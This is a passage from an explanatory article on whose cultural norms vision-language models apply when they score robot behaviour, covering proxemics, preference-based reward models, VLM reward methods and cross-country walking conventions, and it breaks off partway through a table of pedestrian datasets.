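# Whose Norms Vision-Language Models Apply When They Score Robot Behaviour

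## Tacit norms, embodied agents and reward signals

Engineers who build robots for streets, hospitals and homes increasingly use vision-language models (VLMs) to judge how those robots behave. A VLM takes images or video together with text and responds in text or numbers, so it can score a recording of a robot. Researchers use these scores to compare robots, choose between possible movements and train robots by trial and error. Much of what people consider good behaviour around others is unwritten and varies between places and people. A robot's score therefore reflects particular people's norms, and researchers have begun to measure whose norms those are.

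Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor. It slows down, moves to its right and passes with about 60 centimetres to spare. An engineer gives a VLM a video of the encounter and asks it to rate how well the robot passed on a scale from 1 to 5. The model outputs 4.

The robot is an embodied agent, meaning a robot, vehicle or simulated body that acts in physical space under the control of a program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. If the engineer feeds the 4 back into training, it becomes a reward signal, which a learning or planning system uses as a measure of how good a piece of behaviour was. The VLM that produces the signal is then the reward model. Training changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the VLM gives a 4 to a pass on the right and a 3 to an otherwise identical pass on the left, the robot will keep right after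 enough training, although nobody wrote that rule down.

The engineer's instructions to the model may leave much unspecified. In *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for designing rewards, the VLM rates a video from 1 (an unrelated or failed attempt) to 5 (all actions and goals performed as intended), based on goal completion, correct actions and the order of steps. A delivery robot could do well on all of these while brushing the pedestrian's sleeve. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, similarly point out that a robot may reach its destination efficiently and still fail because it cut in front of someone or entered their personal space. The field of social navigation therefore studies robot movement that respects people's comfort and conventions as well as avoiding collisions. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in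 *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not get worse, and perhaps improves.

### What people do and what they approve of

Whether the pedestrian's experience got worse depends on what the pedestrian expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in different situations, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. The entry also reports considerable evidence that these rules shape people's thinking in ways they hardly notice, although people can also state, teach and question them. A tacit norm is a shared expectation of this kind that people follow and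 enforce, usually without stating it. Francis and colleagues observe that the norms that could guide a robot often go unspoken, so an engineer cannot just collect a list of them and has to infer them from examples of behaviour or from people's reactions to it.

Those two kinds of evidence can conflict. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated the descriptive norm, what most people do, from the injunctive norm, what most people approve or disapprove of. They tested the difference in a hospital parking garage, where they either littered the floor or cleaned it and put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car. On the way to their cars, 139 visitors passed an assistant who either dropped a handbill or just walked by. Although disapproval of littering was strong and widespread throughout, 41% of visitors threw their own handbill on the ground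 in the littered garage, against 11% in the clean one. When the assistant had just drawn attention to the floor by littering, the gap widened to 54% against 6%.

A dataset about human movement may record either norm. Tracks of pedestrians in a station show what people do, including the commuter who cuts through a family group to catch a train. A robot that learned from those tracks could match the descriptive norm and still annoy people. Other datasets record approval. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos, and the correct answer to each is what the person wearing the camera should do next. Approval of a human act does not settle what a robot may do. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep a greater distance from people than a robot guide.

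The norms fall into four broad areas: movement (which side to pass on, how fast, whether to overtake), space (how close to come), safety (how much risk to accept on someone else's behalf) and cooperation (when to give way, wait or help). These areas overlap and can conflict. One of the *EGONORMIA* videos shows a hiking partner stuck in mud, where safety norms favour keeping back but cooperation norms favour helping. Priorities also shift with the task. Francis and colleagues report the example of a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug to a doctor, where reaching the doctor matters more than politeness.

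Some of these norms are coordination norms, conventions that work because everyone follows the same one. Francis and colleagues point out that without an existing convention, there is no reason to prefer driving on the left or on the right. Problems arise only when people drive on different sides. Passing distance doesn't work this way, because a person may dislike a close pass even where close passes are usual. It can easily become a contested norm, one on which the people affected by the behaviour disagree.

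### Hall's four distances

Most robotics work on distance goes back to the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall. His *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior* (1963) defined proxemics as the study of how people unconsciously structure the distance between them in daily interactions. *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) described four zones, each with a close and a far phase, that robot designers still use.

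| Zone | Close phase | Far phase |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | contact or nearly so | 6–18 inches (15–46 cm) |
| Personal | 1.5–2.5 feet (46–76 cm) | 2.5–4 feet (0.76–1.2 m) |
| Social | 4–7 feet (1.2–2.1 m) | 7–12 feet (2.1–3.7 m) |
| Public | 12–25 feet (3.7–7.6 m) | 25 feet (7.6 m) or more |

Hall based the boundaries between zones on changes in what people perceive of each other. In early trials, the linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and they measured the distance whenever they agreed that Hall's voice had changed. This gave eight distances, which Hall later thought were too many. Other boundaries come from touch and smell. People begin to feel the warmth of another body at the edge of the intimate zone, and at the outer limit of the personal zone they can just touch fingers with their arms stretched out.

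Hall compiled the figures from observations of and interviews with healthy, middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business and the professions. He called the result a first approximation and warned that it was not representative of human behaviour in general, "or even of American behavior in general". He wrote that Black Americans, Spanish Americans and people from southern European cultures had very different patterns. Noise or dim light brought even his own subjects closer together. Hall did not regard the number of zones as universal either. He linked the four zones to the kinds of relationship that Western people distinguish, and thought that in Spain and Portugal, for instance, the main division was between family and everyone else.

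These cautions are often dropped when the zones are applied to robots. Francis and colleagues illustrate pedestrian comfort with circles at 0.45 and 1.2 metres, though they add that proxemics is a controversial field. In Cai and colleagues' general planning scheme, the robot's path must stay at least a distance *d*_min from every person nearby. The scheme leaves that value open, and Hall's distances are the obvious choice. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) goes further and uses the zones to define levels of danger. Its dataset contains 1,243 images from a robot's camera, labelled by hand from "minimum" to "high", where "high" means that a person is within the close personal space and that collision or discomfort is unavoidable without immediate action. At 60 centimetres, the robot in the corridor would fall into that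 class. Yet these risk labels rest on distances that Hall used mostly to describe how some Americans in the 1960s talked, worked or sat together, and Francis and colleagues note that people may come closer than usual in a narrow corridor.

### From comparisons to a reward

Few people could say whether a pass at 60 centimetres deserves a 3 or a 4. It is easier to watch two passes and say which was better, so many studies collect pairwise comparisons. In *ROOT* (2026), a study of rewards for simulated robot bodies, human raters saw two videos in random order and chose the one that better matched a description, or reported no clear distinction. VLMs can also make such comparisons. *R2S-Eval* (2026) instructs a VLM to compare two robots from descriptions of their videos and answer A or B. The instructions count smooth, steady action in a robot's favour and jerky or hesitant action against it.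 These criteria are sensible for comparing how well robots perform a task, but in the corridor they would count against a robot that paused to let the pedestrian go first.

To turn comparisons into a reward, researchers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each piece of behaviour a reward *r* and relates the rewards to the chance that a rater prefers A to B:

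P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Let A be a slow, wide pass with a reward of 2, and B a quick, close pass with a reward of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal rewards would give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability as 2 and 1. In practice, the researcher starts with the choices and adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit them as closely as possible.

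The formula treats disagreement as chance. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick the slow pass. Perhaps all 100 lean mildly towards it and would sometimes choose differently, or perhaps 73 always want a wide berth and the other 27 are hospital staff in a hurry who always want the robot out of the way. The fitted difference in reward is about 1 in both cases. A policy that maximises this reward will choose the slow pass every time, not 73% of the time, whenever both options are possible, so in the second case the 27 will never get what they want. Ties can also disappear. *ROOT* reports the share of raters who preferred its method after leaving out everyone who saw no clear distinction, which is reasonable for comparing methods but hides how many people did not mind.

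### Country as a stand-in for culture

If the raters disagree, an obvious next step is to group them, which researchers usually do by country. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as their proxy for culture. The reasons are mostly practical. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) describes the choice as pragmatic, given the available datasets. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments of pictured behaviour in 16 countries, argues that countries reflect shared history and lived experience and offer a workable way to tag data by place.

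Country is a good proxy for culture only if people within a country resemble one another and people in different countries differ, according to Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*. They pooled 558 studies that had used the best-known questionnaire framework for cultural values, Geert Hofstede's, and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. If so, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their values by only about a tenth, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. Schools, laws and media have long been organised by country, which gives some reason to expect values to cluster that way and is a better argument for the proxy than convenience. But Taras and colleagues think occupation and social class may mark cultural boundaries better than nationality does.

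That figure concerns answers to questions about values, many of them related to work, so it should not be applied unchanged to walking or standing. Country is a nearly perfect proxy for the side of the road on which people drive, because national law usually fixes it. It could be a much weaker proxy for personal distance. Researchers have measured differences in personal distance both between and within countries, and the strength of the proxy has to be judged from those measurements case by case.

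Labels can be even cruder than nationality. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". In 28% of the papers that Zhou and colleagues examined, the researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts that such proxies are useful but warns that they can make a culture look fixed and uniform, and recommends that researchers justify the ones they choose. A robot that applied "the Japanese distance" to everyone in Japan would make the same mistake by ignoring differences in age and mobility.

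### Three sets of people

Even with a perfect record of every country's norms, a developer would still have to choose which country's norms to apply. Suppose a company films its corridor videos in a Toronto hospital, pays crowdworkers in Nairobi to compare them and sells the robot to a care home in Seoul. The videos show how visitors and staff move in one Canadian building, and the crowdworkers' preferences become the reward. The care home's residents have to live with the robot, but the company has recorded neither their behaviour nor their opinions.

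Published datasets draw on these people in different ways. Rezaei and colleagues took the videos for *EGONORMIA* from an existing collection, had two human validators check the right action for each, and handled disagreements themselves. The labels are not based on what the people in the videos would have wanted. Yerukola and colleagues took more care to match labellers to places. They recruited 212 annotators from the 16 countries, an average of about 13 per country, and had three judge each pair of images. But image generators produced or altered the pictures in about 93% of the pairs, so most pairs contain no real people whose habits could be recorded. Rudas and Kuzmenko do not report who assigned their danger labels.

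When an engineer asks a general-purpose VLM for a score, as in the corridor example, nobody has labelled the video, so the norms come from the unknown people whose writing, pictures and ratings were used to train the model. Those people may agree with the pedestrian about which side to pass on but disagree about whether 60 centimetres is enough space, and the engineer can't tell from a single score of 4 out of 5.

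## How a vision-language model turns physical behaviour into a score

A score like the 4 in the corridor depends on more than the video. The engineer also gives the model a description of the task and usually a longer prompt with instructions on what to look at and how to answer, which may include a rubric defining each score. If a developer has trained the model further on robot videos, the labels on those videos also affect the score. So does pretraining, every VLM's original training on a very large collection of text and images.

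A norm can enter through the task text, the prompt, the rubric, the training labels or pretraining. An engineer can read and edit the first three. Training labels are harder to check because there may be tens of thousands of them, and pretraining is harder still. The main methods use these inputs differently.

| Method | Question for the model | Where a norm can enter, besides pretraining | Social judgment? |
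|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | How well does the image fit the sentence? | Task text | No |
| Pairwise preference | Which image is closer to the goal? | Task text | No |
| End-of-video rubric | How much of the task did the robot complete? | Task text, rubric, labels | No |
| Frame-by-frame progress | How far has the robot got? | Task text, demonstrations | No |
| Probability of "True" | Has the robot completed the task? | Task text | No |
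| Description, then assessment | How close is this to success? | Task text, a criterion the model writes | Only if the model includes one |
| Social cost in a planner | How should the robot move near this person? | Prompt | Yes |

Most work in the field scores robots on task completion. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that estimate how far a robot has advanced with its task. Most of these models take the goal from a sentence, and the survey warns that language can leave out physical details. A norm that the sentence doesn't mention may therefore have no effect on the score.

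### Matching an image to a sentence

An early method used CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. CLIP's developers trained the networks on captioned images so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this similarity into a reward for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. Their method, VLM-RM, takes an image of a simulated robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". If **s** is the image vector and **g** the sentence vector, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

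R = (**g** · **s**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**s**‖)

An optional second sentence describes the ordinary state of the scene, for example "a humanoid robot". The program draws a line L through the vectors of the two sentences and moves the image vector part of the way towards that line. With all three vectors scaled to length 1, the reward becomes:

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

Setting α to 0 gives the cosine again. Setting it to 1 discards everything in the image that does not lie along the line between the two descriptions. This helps remove irrelevant detail, but the two descriptions determine what counts as irrelevant. If they are "a robot in a corridor" and "a robot at the end of a corridor", the calculation is likely to remove a pedestrian pressed against the wall.

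Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses. It learned five of them, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. CLIP may also fail to distinguish a robot passing a person at 60 centimetres from one passing at 90 centimetres. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of the four CLIP models tested.

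Even a better model would give the wrong reward if the sentence left out part of what the person wants. Rocamonde and colleagues point out this problem and recommend independent monitoring of robots trained this way.

### Comparing two images

Raw scores from VLMs can be noisy, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons instead. A simulated robot tries out movements, and the program stores images of the results. It then picks two images at random and prompts a VLM to describe each one and state whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The program repeats the VLM's answers in a second prompt and asks which image is better. The VLM outputs 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if it cannot determine which is better or detects no difference.

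The program throws away the −1 pairs and uses the rest to train a small network that gives every image a reward. It does this with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting the network to reduce the following loss:

loss = −log P(preferred image beats the other)

If the preferred image currently has a reward one point higher than the other, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If its reward is one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards toward the opposite order. The robot then practises with the updated rewards and produces new images for the next round of comparisons.

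Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and folding a cloth. It outperformed the rival scoring methods on all seven, and on six it did at least as well as training on preferences calculated from each task's hand-written reward.

Only the goal description changes from task to task, so an engineer would have to add a norm there. One of the seven tasks suggests that this can work. Its goal text asks the robot to bring a container of water as close as possible to a red circle without spilling too much. The trained robot got there without spilling any, while robots trained with the other scoring methods either left the container where it was or spilled a lot. An engineer could add "without crowding the pedestrian" in the same way, though the VLM's idea of crowding would still come from pretraining.

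Without such a phrase, the method tends to filter out manners. Two images of a parcel outside the right door, one taken after a polite trip and one after a rude trip, do not differ in achieving the goal, so the correct answer is −1 and the program discards the pair. A single image also cannot show whether the robot slowed down. For three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent so that the VLM would concentrate on the drawer, ball or cube. That makes sense for pushing a cube, but nobody could judge a robot's conduct from an image that doesn't show the robot.

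Later variants show the VLM more images but still ask it about the task. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), the VLM receives the first, middle and last frames of each clip and picks the sequence that performs the task better. Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, has the VLM rank several images at once and fits the rewards with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. On simulated manipulation tasks, rankings worked about as well as pairwise comparisons.

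Wang and colleagues warn that a VLM's biases could pass into the reward and then into the policy, and suggest examining how a robot behaves before using it where safety is critical.

### Scoring progress and success

Several newer reward models do output scores, but their developers first train them on robot data. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two VLMs to score a whole video from 1 to 5. Each score describes the final state, judged against requirements that come from the task command. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress with major or multiple requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met.

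Most of the training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues gave a 5 to each one they used, since the demonstrations had succeeded. They then created failures from the same videos, either by cutting a video short or by having a language model write a different command for it, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot would score badly on "clean the pot". A second collection, RoboArena, supplied real failures that people had already scored for progress. Under this procedure, a demonstration in which the arm swung close to someone's face would get a 5 as long as the pepper ended up in the pot.

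To compare reward models, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot, with a human check of every label. They gave 22 VLMs the videos and task descriptions and asked for scores from 1 to 5. Their measure was the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted score r̂ and the correct score r:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

| Rank | Model | Error across all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
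|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Performance varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, so a good average is weak evidence that a model will accurately score a new robot in a new building.

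The errors matter for training. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the robot trained with it. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested it 20 times after each training run. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75% with rewards from a person, 50% with RoboReward 8B and only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 90% with rewards from a person, 80% with RoboReward 8B and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

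A model could do well on this measure and still favour one side of the corridor. Suppose its only mistake is to take one point off every second left-hand pass. Even on a test set of only left-hand passes, its average error would be 0.5, lower than that of any model in the table.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, score every frame instead of the whole video. For expert demonstrations, they assume that progress rises steadily with time. Frame *t* of a video with *T* frames therefore gets the label:

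p_t = t / T

Their model also learns to predict whether the robot has finished and which of two videos shows the task performed better. The training set contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. A program builds the comparisons without new human ratings. It ranks a success above a failure, a video that matches the command above one that does not, and a video played forwards above one with a section played backwards.

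These labels reflect the habits of whoever gave the demonstrations. If an expert steers a robot down the corridor and stops for five seconds to let someone pass, the labels keep rising during the stop, and the model can learn to treat waiting as progress. Reversing is riskier because a robot that backs out of a doorway to make room may look like a demonstration played backwards, and Liang and colleagues give falling scores to sections played backwards.

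*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also takes its labels from the order of frames. One of its three reward models compares the current frame with an earlier one and outputs +1 if the robot is now closer to the goal or −1 if it was closer before. Backing up for a pedestrian could therefore lower the robot's reward, even if doing so was considerate.

Another method needs no extra training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give a VLM the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task. They then take the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

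r_t = log p("True" | video up to time *t*, instruction)

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69, and 0.9 gives −0.11. Chen and colleagues tested this reward on 497 videos of successful tasks. With one open VLM, the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames was 0.94, compared with 0.32 for an earlier method in which the same VLM wrote out progress scores. But because every video showed a success, a model could do well just by giving later frames higher scores. They acknowledge that frame order cannot show whether a reward depends on the instruction, and tested this separately by pairing videos with the wrong commands.

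With any of these task scores, a polite trip and a rude trip to the same door can get the same reward. The robot may still learn to prefer the rude one, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. At a discount of 1% per step, a final reward of 5 is worth 2.74 if the robot squeezes past the pedestrian and arrives after 60 steps, but only 2.47 if it takes a polite route and arrives after 70.

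### Describing before scoring

VLMs often assume that a robot has done what it was supposed to do. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", although the robot was folding it. The model wrote a program that gave higher rewards for larger changes in the picture between frames. Under that rule, a robot that stopped for a pedestrian would receive very little reward while it waited.

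Their method, Describe and Assess, separates the description of a video from its evaluation:

1. A VLM lists the things in the scene, whether or not they matter to the task.
2. A VLM that does not know the task describes what the robot does, usually from about eight frames.
3. A model receives the description and the task but not the video. It writes down what success would look like and scores each moment from 0 to 1 against that criterion.

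If *l* is the task, *d* the description and *c* the criterion, the last step is:

c = C(l, d), r = A(d, c)

The list in the first step was important. In one test, Memmel and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The full method reached 0.626, but removing the list lowered this to 0.457 because the descriptions often left out objects that mattered.

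They also built a benchmark of 54 videos, half of them failures. Using Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, Describe and Assess scored 0.67 on the same kind of ranking measure, against 0.56 for Robometer, 0.43 for RoboReward and 0.24 for TOPReward. With GPT-6 Astra, it had the best results on this benchmark and on Robometer's and RoboReward's. The method also worked on a real robot that was meant to put fruit in a bowl but kept picking up an ice cream cone. About 90 minutes of training raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 100%. With TOPReward, which gave high scores to both objects, the success rate ended up at 5%.

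Describe and Assess leaves more room for unwritten norms than the other task scores, because the model writes its own definition of success. Given "take the parcel to the end of the corridor", its definition might require only that the parcel arrive, or also that nobody had to jump out of the way. Pretraining would largely determine which definition the model writes, but an engineer can save and read it.

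Distance is harder to convey. The model that assigns the score never receives the video, so if the description says only "the robot passes a person", the 60-centimetre distance is lost. Memmel and colleagues list precise spatial relationships and absolute distances as a weakness of their method because both are hard to put into words.

### Adding a social cost to a planner

Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, ask a VLM directly about manners. Their robot has a motion planner, a program that compares possible movements several times a second and picks the one with the lowest cost. A cost works like a reward with the sign reversed. The planner adds up three of them:

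C = α C_goal + β C_obst + γ C_social

The first term favours movement towards the destination and the second discourages collisions. For the third, the robot sends a VLM a camera image whenever it detects a person, a gesture or a door. The prompt includes the robot's current direction and speed, an instruction to follow general walking etiquette, and specific rules, including "Move to the right when passing by a person" and a rule against obstructing others. The VLM chooses a direction (left, straight or right) and a change of speed (slow down, speed up, stay constant or stop).

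The program converts this answer into a recommended speed v_h and turning rate w_h. It then compares them with the speed *v* and turning rate *w* of each movement the planner is considering:

C_social = w_l |v − v_h| + w_a |w − w_h|

The weights w_l and w_a determine how much speed and direction matter, while γ determines how much social behaviour matters compared with reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. With γ at zero, the robot would ignore the VLM's advice. Cai and colleagues generalise the formula, with separate costs for social behaviour, agreement with the VLM, how clearly a movement reveals the robot's goal and how natural it looks. Each cost has its own weight, which someone has to choose.

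Song and colleagues tested their system on a small wheeled robot with GPT-4V as the VLM. In each of four scenarios, seven participants met the robot three times under each method, for a total of 21 runs per method and scenario. Afterwards they rated statements about the robot from 1 to 5, for instance whether it had kept a safe and comfortable distance. The table compares the full system with the same planner without the social cost.

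| Scenario | Success, without → with | Collisions, without → with | Rating, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 100% → 100% | 29% → 14% | 3.99 → 4.31 |
| Meeting head-on, person signals stop | 0% → 100% | 19% → 0% | 3.38 → 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 90% → 100% | 19% → 5% | 3.57 → 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 100% → 100% | 38% → 10% | 3.59 → 4.04 |

The collision figures include near misses in which a researcher had to step in. A third system, trained to imitate robots that people had steered, did worse than both planners on almost every measure.

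On average, the social cost raised the success rate by 27 percentage points and lowered the collision rate by 19. Nearly all of the gain in success came from the stop gesture, which the simpler planner could not recognise because it relied on a laser scanner. The fall in collisions is more impressive because it appeared in all four scenarios. But the full system had a camera as well as etiquette rules, so the trials cannot show how much the rules contributed.

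The keep-right rule came from Song and colleagues, who compare it to North American driving. They suggest rewriting the prompt to "move to the left" for countries where people walk on the left. Because the norm is written in the prompt, it is easy to find and change for anyone who knows the local custom.

### One corridor, two kinds of score

Suppose the delivery robot is told to take a parcel to the end of the corridor, and an engineer has three videos of its encounter with a pedestrian. In the original, the robot passes on the right, as before, and delivers the parcel. The second video is a mirror image, so the robot passes on the left. In the third, the robot stops until the pedestrian has gone by, and the video ends when the robot is about halfway to its destination.

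RoboReward's rubric should give the first two videos a 5, because the parcel arrived. The third would probably get a 2 or a 3.

Suppose that in VLM-Social-Nav, the VLM recommends slowing down and moving right when the robot and the pedestrian meet. Suppose also that the program converts this into a speed of 0.18 metres per second and a turning rate of −0.3 radians per second, where negative means right, and that both weights are 1. If the prompt contains the keep-left rule instead, the turning rate becomes +0.3.

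| Robot's behaviour | RoboReward rubric (higher is better) | Social cost, keep-right prompt (lower is better) | Social cost, keep-left prompt (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows, passes on the right | 5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Slows, passes on the left | 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Stops and waits | 2 or 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In this example, the original video gets full marks for the task, but its social cost is either the lowest or the highest of the three, depending on one word in the prompt. Waiting scores poorly on both measures, though many pedestrians would appreciate it. It loses task points because the parcel has not arrived, and it has a social cost because the formula penalises any departure from the one action the VLM recommended, even a more cautious one.

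None of these numbers depends on the 60-centimetre gap. RoboReward's rubric does not mention distance, and VLM-Social-Nav's prompt lets the VLM choose only a direction and a change of speed. In that system, the robot's distance from a person depends mainly on the ordinary obstacle cost, which is much the same for a person as for a piece of furniture.

### From social advice to trained policies

VLM-Social-Nav uses the VLM's advice while the robot is moving and does not train a policy on it. A policy trained on that advice would reflect the VLM's preferences even when no VLM was running. Recent navigation research has come close to training such a policy but has mostly used other rewards.

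*SocialNav* (2025) trains a navigation model by reinforcement learning with hand-written reward rules, and names VLM-based rewards as a promising next step. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve a small VLM that recommends socially acceptable movements. The reward depends on how close the VLM's answers are in meaning to those in an existing dataset, so the norms come from that dataset rather than from another VLM. *Think When It Matters* (2026) combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a VLM that the robot consults only under certain conditions. Cai and colleagues discuss VLMs as evaluators of robot behaviour in their 2026 survey, and their main example from social navigation is still VLM-Social-Nav.

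A more open-ended social judgment might involve telling when someone wants a robot's attention. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) tested whether a VLM could do this, using recordings from a university café. Over five days, an operator steered a rubbish bin on wheels around the café, where it approached people 106 times. The operator deliberately had it interrupt conversations and come up behind people to provoke a wide range of reactions.

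Their program consults the VLM when a person's gaze shifts or when the robot comes within 1.2 metres, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone. For one version, they ask the VLM to interpret the same two-second clip five times and measure how much the answers disagree:

u = 1 − (number of answers in the largest group) / 5

If three answers indicate that the person wants to interact and two indicate the opposite, u is 0.4. When u is above a chosen threshold, the robot waits for clearer signs before deciding. This is more cautious than acting on a single score. But Bu and colleagues attribute the VLM's social abilities to "broad cultural priors" from its training, and all five answers draw on the same priors, so five matching answers are not equivalent to agreement among five people in the café.

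## How walking and personal distance differ between places and groups

A VLM that gives a robot a higher score for passing on the right, or a lower one for leaving a gap of 60 centimetres, may be correct in one building and wrong in another. To check the scores, a researcher has to know how people in that building walk and how much space they want. Location predicts fairly well which side people pass on, but it predicts their preferred distance much less well, because that distance varies more among people within a country than between countries.

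### Passing on the right or the left

In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) observed how people avoid each other in a 1.75-metre-wide corridor at a hospital in Bordeaux. Forty volunteers aged 18 to 30 walked along it alone, past a person standing still, or towards someone coming the other way. They slightly preferred to pass the standing person on the right, and the preference was much stronger when both people were moving.

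Moussaïd and colleagues explain keeping to one side as a coordination norm. People benefit from doing what most others do, so a small majority can grow until nearly everyone keeps to the same side. This would explain why different regions have settled on different sides. The side need not match the rule for cars, since pedestrians in some parts of Britain keep right even though cars drive on the left.

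People in Japan tend to walk on the left. Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, used laser sensors to track pedestrians for about six hours in an underground passage between a shopping area and a railway station in Osaka. People walked mainly on the left in all three corridors studied, but they tended to overtake on the right, near the middle of the corridor. The simple rewrite that Song and colleagues suggested for their robot's prompt, "Move to the left when passing by a person", would therefore work in Osaka when someone was coming towards the robot, but it would send the robot to the wrong side of someone it was overtaking.

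The preference for one side is weaker when walkers don't have to coordinate with each other. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), people walked around a box in a corridor, and between 17 and 20 of 32 turned left, depending on the box. If walkers chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about one time in five. The paper tentatively links its results to driving and subway rules in Japan. In *Go left or right?* (2019), 64 people crossed a circle to the opposite point, and about 69% of the recorded choices were detours to the right. Most participants favoured one side without always choosing it, though one went left every time.

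Handedness may account for some of these individual differences. *Lane formation in an active particle model with chirality for pedestrian traffic* (2022) cites a comparison of pedestrians in the United States and Britain in which handedness affected the side they chose. Handedness cannot easily explain why Osaka differs from Bordeaux, since most people in both cities are right-handed. Destinations matter too. According to *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social navigation, people tend to keep to the right half of a hallway, but some walk on the left because they are about to turn left.

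Countries also differ in how likely pedestrians are to follow someone who crosses against a red light. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* found that Japanese pedestrians were half as likely to do so as French ones.

### The ACME recordings

Most datasets of pedestrian movement come from a single country. *Bi3* (2026) recorded 74 people in the United States and France, but traffic keeps to the right in both. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared places with different conventions. Teams at eight sites in five countries collected 29.35 hours of data from robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracks from overhead cameras. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the tracks cover only seven sites in four countries.

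| Site | Setting | Overhead hours | Tracks | Usual passing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, Germany | Campus, all outdoors | 7.3 | 4,892 | Right |
| Michigan, US | Campus | 5.1 | 3,728 | Right |
| Carnegie Mellon, US | Campus | 2.7 | 1,987 | Right |
| George Mason, US | Campus | 2.3 | 3,186 | Right |
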